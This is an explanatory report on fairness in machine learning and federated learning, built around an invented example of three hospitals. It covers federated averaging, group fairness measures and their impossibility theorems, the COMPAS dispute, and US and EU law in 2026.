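# Fairness in Machine Learning and Federated Learning, and Why Data Valuation Needs Its Own Criteria

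## Three parties with a claim to fairness from a machine learning system

Machine learning turns past examples into a rule for making predictions. Hospitals, banks and employers use such rules to decide whom to test, lend to or interview, and researchers on fairness in machine learning study who gains and who loses as a result. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) take an employer who accepts or rejects job applicants as a typical case, and describe the absence of discrimination as one way to understand fairness there. Researchers who work on models that several organisations train together also use "fairness" to cover how evenly the finished model serves those organisations, and whether each gets credit or pay in line with the data it supplied.

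This section illustrates its definitions with an invented example. Three hospitals, A, B and C, want one model that flags patients for a follow-up test. A and B each have 4,500 patient records, and their patients are very similar. C has 1,000 records. Of the 800 records that belong to patients from an ethnic minority, C holds 600 and A and B hold 100 each. Confidentiality rules prevent the hospitals from pooling their records.

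### Models, test sets and errors

Training data are the examples from which a model learns. Here each example describes one past patient, with measurements such as age and blood pressure and a label recording whether the patient turned out to have the condition. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the formula's predictions are from the labels. The trained model is the formula with its final parameters, which a doctor can apply to new patients.

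A model may fit quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new patients, so developers measure it on a test set of records held back from training. *Datasets*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, recommends this because success on different examples is stronger proof that a model is fit for use. The composition of the test set matters too. If the hospitals drew 1,000 test records at random from their 10,000, about 80 would belong to minority patients. Twenty extra mistakes among those 80 would lower accuracy for minority patients by about 25 percentage points but the overall score by only two.

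A model that sorts cases into classes, here "flag" and "do not flag", is a classifier, and it can go wrong in two ways. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 test patients have the condition:

| | Has the condition (100) | Does not have it (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Model does not flag the patient | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

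The 20 false negatives are sick patients who miss their follow-up test, and the 90 false positives are healthy patients who get a needless one. The false negative rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 89%. A model that never flagged anyone would reach 90% accuracy and find no sick patients, which is a good reason to measure the two kinds of error separately. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses the four cells of this table, called a confusion matrix, to explain most of the common measures of fairness between groups of people.

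Errors are counted against the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong. A lesson from a University of Washington course uses the example of college admissions, where a false negative is a student whom the historical data mark "admit" and the model rejects. This treats the old admissions decisions as correct. The hospitals have a milder form of the same problem. If doctors missed the condition in some past patients, the labels contain those mistakes, and the error rates will not show them.

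### Training one model without pooling the records

Federated learning lets several parties train one model while their raw data stay where they are. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term at Google, with mobile phones in mind. They called the participants clients and the computer that coordinates them the server. Their algorithm, federated averaging, is still the usual starting point. It runs in rounds:

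1. The server selects some of the clients, in the original version a random fraction of them.
2. The server sends each selected client the current model.
3. Each selected client trains that model further on its own data, often with several passes over them.
4. The clients send their changed parameters back. The records themselves never leave.
5. The server averages the returned parameters, and the average is the model for the next round.

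The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, the clients together have $n$, and $w_{t+1}^k$ stands for the parameters that client $k$ returns in round $t$, the new model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

When all three hospitals take part, A and B each have a weight of 0.45 and C has 0.10. Suppose a parameter is 0.40 when the round begins, and local training changes it to 0.50 at A, 0.54 at B and 0.10 at C. The server computes 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.54 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.478, so the shared value rises even though training on C's patients' data sharply lowered C's local value. Equal weights would have given 0.38.

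The weights follow from minimising the average loss over all examples, wherever they are held. Counting each record the same is a defensible kind of equality, but it gives the records of A and B 90% of the weight in that average. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, a critical review of 121 papers, that weighting by size favours dominant clients and over time produces models that perform poorly for smaller ones.

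Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging relies on this, since every round begins with the same model at every selected client. The extra training at the clients also reduces communication, and the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which clients do only one step of training per round.

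Keeping the records local does not make the exchange of updates perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues point out that for some simple text models, the update reveals exactly which words a user typed. But the server usually cannot see who the patients are, so it cannot tell from the updates alone how the model treats the minority among them.

### A few institutions or millions of devices

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe two common forms of federation, cross-silo and cross-device. In cross-silo learning the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. The server can identify each one, and because they are almost always available, each can take part in every round. In cross-device learning the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them. A phone typically joins only while it is idle,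 charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server might pick between 50 and 5,000 devices for a round, with at least 5% expected to drop out, and each device will probably take part at most once in a training task. The boundary is loose, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations in the cross-silo case.

The parties' roles depend on the form of the federation. Taik and colleagues observe that a phone's owner both provides data and is affected by the resulting model, whereas a bank or hospital that acts as a client uses the model to make decisions about other people. The form also affects how much client selection matters. Among millions of phones, the owners of old devices with poor connections may hardly ever take part in a round, whereas three hospitals can all take part every time. Rewarding a particular supplier of data requires identifying that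 supplier, which is routine among hospitals and hard among anonymous phones.

Hospitals A, B and C form a cross-silo federation in which each records the same measurements about different patients. Organisations can also combine different information about the same people, as when a bank and a shop in one town share customers, but this requires a different training method.

### Patients, hospitals as users, hospitals as suppliers

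Three parties can demand fairness from the hospitals' model, and two of them are the same organisations in different roles.

The patients are the decision subjects, the people the model makes predictions about. A minority patient can complain that the model is wrong about people like them more often than about others.

The hospitals use the model. C's managers can complain that the model they helped train works worse on C's patients than on A's and B's.

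The hospitals are also contributors because they supplied the data. Managers at any of the three can complain that their hospital's credit or pay does not match what its records added to the model.

Similar complaints arise outside medicine. Salazar and colleagues describe a loan-approval model that works well for large banks and poorly for small ones, which gives the small banks a complaint as users. They also describe a traffic model for which a city that sends good data gets the same reward as a city that sends noisy data, which gives the first city a complaint as a supplier. Equal reward is the default in federated learning, because every client normally receives the same finished model. Shi, Yu and Leung (2021) note in *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* that clients who contributed more may see this as unfair and stay away in future.

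"Contributor" is a broader term than "client". A company that sells a dataset to a model's developer is a contributor, even though it takes no part in a federation. The patients might also claim to be contributors, since the records are about them. But writers on federated learning usually treat the organisation or device that holds the data as the contributor, so in the example the contributors are the hospitals.

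### One word for models and for reward schemes

The word "fairness" can thus describe either a model or a scheme for handing out rewards. One checks the first by running the model on people's data and comparing the errors, and the second by comparing what each contributor received with what they contributed. Surveys of federated learning list both kinds under the heading of fairness.

Shi and colleagues list seven notions of fairness and say whose interest each is meant to serve. Group fairness and "good-intent" fairness, which limits the loss of the worst-off group, protect the people who use the model or are affected by it. Performance distribution fairness (similar accuracy at every client) and selection fairness (a reasonable chance to take part in training) mainly serve the clients. Contribution fairness requires a client's payoff to be proportional to its contribution. Regret distribution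 fairness and expectation fairness apply when rewards come out of the model's future earnings, and they concern how evenly the wait for payment is spread among clients.

The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026; first published in conference proceedings in 2025) gives nearly the same list. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) lists only two entries. The table sorts the entries of five surveys by the party whose claim they express.

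| Survey | Decision subjects | Clients as users | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | group, good-intent | performance distribution, selection | contribution, regret distribution, expectation |
| Mukhtiar and colleagues | group, good-intent | performance distribution, client-level | contribution, regret distribution, expectation |
| Salazar and colleagues | group, individual | performance distribution, selection | contribution |
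| Taik and colleagues | group | performance, participation | collaborative |
| Huang and colleagues | no separate entry | performance | collaboration |

Selection fairness only roughly fits its column, because a client that the server never selects has a complaint both as a user of the model and as a contributor to its training. Shi and colleagues explain that such a client is less likely to get a model that suits its data and also loses any reward for taking part.

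Mukhtiar and colleagues also sort proposed methods into two categories, but these do not clearly separate methods by which party benefits. "Model performance-oriented" methods aim at equally good predictions, while "capability-oriented" methods help weaker clients to take part. The first category includes a method that adjusts clients' updates according to estimated contributions, and the second includes q-FFL, whose purpose is to even out accuracy across devices. They acknowledge that the categories overlap. A reader who wants to know who benefits from a method therefore has to look at what it equalises. The original papers may not make the beneficiary clear either. Taik and colleagues found several that state a fairness objective without saying whether it is for institutional clients or individual users.

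### Terms, and two senses of "group"

Some of the confusion is only about vocabulary. "Collaborative fairness", "collaboration fairness" and "contribution fairness" all mean that rewards should follow contributions, and this report uses "contribution fairness" from here on. It uses "performance fairness" only for comparisons between clients, whereas Shi and colleagues also include group fairness under that heading. They call a notion "individual-level" when it compares single clients, so an "individual" may be a hospital with thousands of patients. In Salazar and colleagues' list, individual fairness concerns people, so two patients with similar histories should get similar predictions, whichever hospital treats them.

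The word "group" causes more trouble. In group fairness it means a protected group, people who share a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age. Mukhtiar and colleagues write of demographic groups of clients, which makes sense when each client is one person's phone but not when the clients are hospitals, because a hospital has no race or sex. Salazar and colleagues warn that a client may hold data from several protected groups at once. Hospital C does, since 400 of its 1,000 patients are not from the minority. Another 200 minority patients are at hospitals A and B, so the error rate at hospital C and the error rate among minority patients are different quantities.

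In work on data valuation, "group" has an unrelated meaning. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, use it for a set of data points that one provider supplies together and that gets a single value. (The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing up what a team has produced.) In that sense all of C's 1,000 records are a group, whether or not the patients have anything in common. From here on, "group" on its own means a protected group, and a set of data points valued together is a batch or a dataset.

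## Measuring and choosing group fairness

The minority patients' complaint about the hospitals' model is a claim about group fairness. To check it, the hospitals must compare the model's results for two groups of patients and decide which results to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and a model can usually meet some of them only by failing others, so the choice of measure largely determines whether the model passes.

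Suppose the hospitals assemble a test set of 1,500 patients and deliberately include many from the minority. Group 1, the majority, has 1,000 patients, 200 of them ill. Group 2, the minority, has 500 patients, 50 of them ill. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that truly has the condition, is 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 2. The model produces these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
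| Ill, flagged (true positives, TP) | 160 | 40 |
| Ill, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 10 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives, FP) | 80 | 45 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 405 |

### Five measures and one set of patients

Four common measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | What must match across groups | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate, (TP + FP) / everyone | 24% | 17% |
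| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 66.7% | 47.1% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly, and it fails demographic parity and predictive parity by a wide margin.

Demographic parity takes no account of who is ill. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. First, a decision maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is chosen. This can happen without malice when there is little training data about one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ, since a model that flagged exactly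 the ill patients would flag 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

Hardt and colleagues proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds, partly because a perfect model always satisfies equalized odds. Under this criterion, the chance that a model flags an ill patient is the same in both groups, and so is the chance that it flags a healthy patient. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. It suits cases where people want the positive decision and the "positive" cases are those who merit it, such as loan applicants who would repay.

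Predictive parity means that flagged patients are equally likely to be ill in every group. Here, two out of three flagged patients in group 1 are ill, but fewer than half of flagged patients in group 2 are. A doctor who notices this may start to take flags on minority patients less seriously.

Calibration, the fifth measure, applies to scores. Most models compute a score between 0 and 1 and then flag everyone above a threshold. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 30% of the patients who score 0.3 turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly weaker version, which only requires the share of ill patients at each score to be the same in both groups. The two versions are nearly interchangeable because relabelling the scores turns the weaker into the stronger, as Barocas and colleagues prove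 in the chapter *Classification*.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of patients who score 0.9 are ill, as are 50% of those who score 0.5, and the model flags everyone who scores 0.5 or more. If 80% of flagged patients in group 1 scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.5, the precision is 82%. If the proportions are reversed in group 2, its precision is 58%.

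Calibration is also easy to achieve. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida, without any fairness constraint, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This usually happens when group membership can be predicted from the data, so a calibrated score is weak evidence that a developer took any care over fairness. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a developer can deliberately make an unfair score look calibrated by ignoring information, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. For instance, a lender who gives every applicant their neighbourhood's average default rate will have accurate averages but will turn away reliable borrowers from poor areas.

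Barocas and colleagues sort group measures into three families, whose names are common in the literature. "Independence" covers demographic parity, "separation" covers equalized odds, and "sufficiency" covers calibration and, for yes-or-no predictions, equal precision and its counterpart for unflagged patients. Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", and Chouldechova calls equal false positive and false negative rates "error rate balance".

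### Why a model cannot satisfy them all

The conflict in the example comes from the base rates. Write $p$ for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. The share of the group that is ill and flagged is TPR·$p$, and the share that is healthy and flagged is FPR·$(1-p)$. So

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\,p}{\mathrm{TPR}\,p + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}} .$$

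Under equalized odds, the ratio FPR/TPR is the same in both groups, here 1/8. Precision can then differ only through $(1-p)/p$, the number of healthy patients for each ill one, which is 4 in group 1 and 9 in group 2. Precision is therefore 1/(1 + 4/8) = 66.7% in group 1 and 1/(1 + 9/8) = 47.1% in group 2. If TPR and FPR are each equal across groups and neither is zero, precision can be equal only when the base rates are.

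Chouldechova rearranges the same relation to solve for the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot \mathrm{TPR} .$$

This implies her theorem that when base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates. For group 2 to reach a precision of 66.7% while the model still catches 80% of the group's ill patients, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.4%. That would reduce needless tests among its 450 healthy patients from 45 to 20, while the false positive rate in group 1 stayed at 10%. Catching more ill patients in group 2 would not be enough, because at a 10% false positive rate the group would need a true positive rate of 180%.

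The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if the model makes no false positives, because its precision is then 100% in every group, or if it catches no ill patients, though such a model is useless.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group with base rate $p$ has a selection rate of FPR + $p$·(TPR − FPR), so two groups with equal error rates have equal selection rates only if their base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case a flag carries no information about illness. To reach a 24% selection rate in group 2, the model would have to flag 120 patients. Only 50 are ill, so at least 70 healthy patients would get a needless test, a false positive rate of at least 15.6%.

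*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score, before any threshold is applied, can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups.

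The core of the proof is short. Let $y$ be the average score of the ill and $x$ the average score of the healthy, the same in both groups. In a calibrated score, the scores in a group add up to the number of ill people in it, so $p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x$, which gives

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y) .$$

If ill patients averaged 0.6, healthy patients would have to average 0.10 in group 1 and 0.044 in group 2. When base rates differ, the two groups can have the same average score for healthy patients ($x$) and the same average score for ill patients ($y$) only if prediction is perfect, with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. When the base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions but does not help doctors tell ill patients from healthy ones. Equal base rates therefore make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a useful score will satisfy them.

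Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if the groups have almost equal base rates or prediction is almost perfect. The smaller the violations, the closer the data must be to one of these cases, so a small gap between base rates allows small violations.

The theorems leave one practical option, because they cover error rates and calibration measured at the same stage, either both for the score or both for the flags. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model can have a calibrated score and flags that satisfy equalized odds. This generally requires a different threshold for each group, so two patients with the same score and the same estimated risk may get different decisions.

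### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems came out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk rating.

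Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating implied about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Other critics of the ProPublica analysis found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova re-examined ProPublica's data on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both sides' figures. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and met predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed between the races across the whole range of cutoffs. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and that 7 was more suitable, but the error rates were also far apart at 7.

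Different base rates explain much of this gap. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Chouldechova's formula implies that, at these base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for black defendants, which widens the gap.

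So Northpointe could not have equalized the two groups' error rates while keeping predictive parity, unless its tool made no false positives. That does not settle who was right. Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it. In her example, high-risk defendants get a maximum penalty and everyone else gets a minimum. The average penalty for non-reoffenders then differs between the groups by the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With penalties of 2 and 12 months and false positive rates of 40% and 20%, non-reoffenders in the first group serve two months longer on average than those in the second.

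The base rates of 51% and 39% may also be inaccurate. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism in this setting as future arrest. If police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ more than the behaviour does, and this error affects every measure that relies on the records.

### Two approaches that do not compare groups

All five measures are averages over groups, and an average can look fine while particular people get arbitrary treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness instead: similar people should get similar treatment. Their version allows randomised decisions, so each person $x$ has a distribution $M(x)$ over outcomes. It requires that, for every pair of people,

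$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y) ,$$

where $d$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand and $D$ measures how different their chances are. If two patients are 0.1 apart on $d$, their probabilities of a flag may differ by at most 0.1. A sharp threshold breaks this rule, since patients who score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical and one gets the test for certain while the other does not.

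Individual fairness requires someone to define $d$, the measure of how similar two patients are in the respects that matter, and Hardt and colleagues note that a suitable measure can be hard to find. If the hospitals base $d$ on past diagnoses, it will include the mistakes in those diagnoses. Individual fairness also does not imply demographic parity, because treating similar patients alike can still produce quite different selection rates when the groups differ in medically relevant ways.

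Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from a different thought. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, for a person with features $x$ in group $a$, and for any other group $a'$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a) ,$$

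where $\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'}$ is the prediction the model would have made if the person's group had been $a'$. Computing it takes a causal model, a set of equations for how each characteristic affects the others. The analyst first uses the person's record to infer the background factors that the equations leave open, then changes the group, and then recomputes everything downstream of it, including the prediction.

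A counterfactual test requires more than editing the ethnicity field in a patient's record and rerunning the model. If minority patients in the area live farther from a clinic and so have fewer past visits on file, the counterfactual patient would have a different number of visits too. Deleting the ethnicity field also does little, because other features can reveal the sensitive attribute. Hardt and colleagues reject this "fairness through unawareness" for that reason, and Barocas and colleagues show that many features, each only slightly correlated with the attribute, can together predict it accurately.

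One way to secure counterfactual fairness is to use only features that group membership does not affect, but this can backfire in medicine. If poverty caused by discrimination makes diabetes more common among the minority, diabetes is a consequence of group membership, and a model that leaves it out will miss sick minority patients. Counterfactual fairness also depends on a causal model. People can dispute that model, and data on predictions, outcomes and groups are not enough to determine which causal model is correct. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics in which intuitions about fairness differ, so no test that uses only those statistics can tell them apart.

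### Whether unequal rates are unfair at all

Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires satisfying the group measures. The best-known argument is in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021). In its example, each person carries a coin with a known chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads the chance off each coin and predicts heads if it is above one half. It uses all the available information and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

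It still fails most of the group measures. In an example with 20 people in each room, ten coins in room 1 have an 80% chance of heads and ten have a 20% chance, while in room 2 the chances are 60% and 40%. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal. But expected precision is 80% in room 1 and 60% in room 2, and the expected false positive rates are 20% and 40%. If the rooms had different numbers of high-chance coins, demographic parity would fail too. Hedden concludes that, of the criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness.

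The impossibility theorems do not apply here because the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because the coins in room 2 are harder to predict. Equalising the error rates would require predicting room 1 less accurately than possible, which would help nobody in room 2.

Critics have mostly disputed the step from coins to people. *People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that each coin's chance is a fact about that coin, whereas a prediction about a person usually rests on data about other people who resemble them. A patient in group 2 can complain that the model sorted them by features chosen because they worked for group 1. *Equalized Odds Is a Requirement of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grant, 2023) revises equalized odds to try to avoid the standard objections and defends the revised version as a matter of procedural fairness. *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness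 Criteria* (Beigang, 2023) proposes comparing only people matched across groups on relevant characteristics, and argues that equalized odds and predictive parity then no longer conflict.

Hedden's example seems to show that an error-rate gap is not always an injustice. It is a weaker objection to measuring such gaps, because real models have no access to anyone's true chances. When the hospitals find that the model misses more minority patients, a likely explanation is that it was trained on too few of their records or lacks a measurement that matters for them, and the hospitals can address either problem. Barocas and colleagues defend equal error rates partly because reporting error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data. Hardt and colleagues add that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who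 can improve them.

### Choosing a measure

The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* recommends deciding on the policy goal first and then finding the statistical property that serves it. For a yes-or-no decision, this mostly means asking whom each type of error affects and how.

In the hospitals' case, a flag leads to a follow-up test, which is mostly a benefit, and the worst error is a missed illness, so equal opportunity fits. If the follow-up is an invasive biopsy, needless flags also do real harm, and equalized odds is the better choice. In criminal sentencing, a flag is a burden, so the false positive rate matters most to the people judged. But the same kind of score can also steer defendants towards support, as with a federal tool that Chouldechova discusses, and then a false negative means a person goes without help. Developers need to write down what "positive"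 means before comparing rates, because in lending some count a repaid loan as the positive outcome and others count a default, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

Equal precision should take priority when people rely on a flag as evidence. If doctors treat every flag as the same evidence of illness, a flag that is right 67% of the time in one group and 47% in the other will mislead them. Telling them both figures may be better than changing the model. Demographic parity makes most sense when the decision maker thinks the groups have an equal claim to a resource regardless of recorded outcomes, or when those outcomes result from discrimination.

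Lending data illustrate the trade-offs between fairness criteria. Barocas and colleagues used Federal Reserve statistics on the credit scores, race and later repayment of 174,047 people, and assumed that a bad loan loses a lender six times what a good one earns. When thresholds were chosen purely for profit, Asian applicants who would repay were twice as likely to get a loan as black applicants who would repay. Equal acceptance rates gave black applicants a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants, which means many more loans to people who would fail to repay. In the original analysis by Hardt and colleagues, a single threshold for everyone was more profitable than equalized odds, which was more profitable than demographic parity. Besides lowering profit, equalized odds can make decisions less accurate, because when a score predicts repayment less well for one group,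 the lender can match error rates only by doing worse than it could for the other group.

All of this assumes that the labels are right, and four of the five measures use them. Suppose doctors missed the condition in 20 patients of group 2, so that 70 were ill but only 50 were recorded as ill. The model was trained on records with the same kind of error, and it flags these 20 at the same 10% rate as other patients recorded as healthy. It then catches 42 of the 70 ill patients, a true positive rate of 60%, but the rate computed from the test set's labels is 80%, the same as for group 1.

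*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used US tool for choosing patients who should get extra care. The tool predicted future health costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Comparing the predictions with recorded costs would not have revealed this disparity. Removing it would have raised the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

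Hospitals that doubt their labels can have specialists re-examine a random sample of patients from each group, including patients the model did not flag, and then compute the rates on that sample. In the meantime, they can use demographic parity as a rough check because it does not require labels, though a gap in selection rates may only reflect a real difference in illness. If nobody can agree on an adequate outcome to predict, Barocas and colleagues think it may be right to stop using machine learning for the task.

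### How many patients a comparison needs

Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside by assuming that the groups are reasonably well balanced, which is rarely true when a protected group is small. The 80% true positive rate in group 2 is based on 50 ill patients, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 12 points either way. If the model treated the two groups identically, the measured gap would still exceed 12 points about one time in twenty. A real gap of 8 points could easily go unnoticed.

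The hospitals would do much worse with a random test set of 1,000 patients, since perhaps 8 of its 80 or so minority patients would be ill. If the model caught 6 of those 8, the confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from roughly 35% to 97%. Estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 250 ill patients, or 2,500 minority patients at a base rate of 10%, but the three hospitals together have only 800.

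A result of "no significant difference" on such data is therefore nearly uninformative. It is better to report the interval and to agree beforehand how large a gap would matter. Pooling several years of records and sampling the small group more heavily both help. People who belong to several disadvantaged groups may suffer harms that don't show up in any one group's average, but checking for these harms means splitting the data into even smaller groups, such as older minority women.

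### Correcting a model

A developer who finds a gap between groups can act before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the records or remove information about the group from the features, which works with any model. During training, they can add a fairness constraint to the training objective. This can preserve the most accuracy, but it requires control of the training process. After training, they can adjust the model's decisions without changing the model. The method of Hardt and colleagues finds the combinations of true and false positive rates that the score can achieve in every group and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. It then sets a threshold for each group to reach those rates, making some decisions at random where thresholds alone are not enough. It needs only the score and the sensitive attribute at the time of the decision. *The Disparate Benefits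 of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2025) found that averaging the predictions of several neural networks, a standard way to improve accuracy, benefited some groups more than others on facial images and medical scans. Adjusting the thresholds afterwards was particularly effective at reducing the disparity. However, this approach explicitly treats people according to their group, which is illegal in some settings.

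### The law in late 2026

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, where a practice harms a protected group disproportionately whatever the intent. Under the four-fifths rule, a common yardstick in employment, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate suggests a problem. In the hospitals' example the ratio is 17/24, or 71%. Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since President Trump signed an executive order against it in April 2025. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its rule (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department removed disparate impact provisions from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (Ma, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal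 Trade Commission followed in August, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. But workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment statute, in 1991, and agencies cannot repeal a statute. The 1991 law also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out group-specific thresholds in much of hiring.

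In US health care, a 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act requires the hospitals it covers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use "patient care decision support tools". The term includes triage flowcharts as well as software, as Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. A federal court has since voided the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but the US health department, HHS (2026), announced on 1 June that the regulation's core protections remain in effect, so the duty concerning decision tools appears to stand. If hospitals A, B and C were in the US, they would need to be able to show that they had looked for gaps between groups, although the rule does not prescribe any of the five measures.

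The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used (European Commission, *Article 10*, as amended). An amending law of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

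The same amendment widened a permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which matters because all group fairness measures require knowing who belongs to which group. Its new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process these data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, and no other party may receive or access them. This ban on sharing makes it harder for three hospitals to compute a joint error rate.

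Article 10 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Technical standards could eventually specify both, but the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for them. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For now, a European developer has to choose a measure and be ready to justify it.

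## Sharing a model fairly among the clients of federated learning

The managers of hospital C want performance fairness, meaning that the shared model should work about as well for their hospital as for A and B. Federated averaging has no mechanism to ensure it. Researchers have tried changing the training objective or giving each client its own model. They disagree about how much of the performance gap between clients should be closed, partly because clients can have little data for different reasons.

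### Why a plain average serves some clients badly

Federated averaging searches for the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k p_k F_k(w) ,$$

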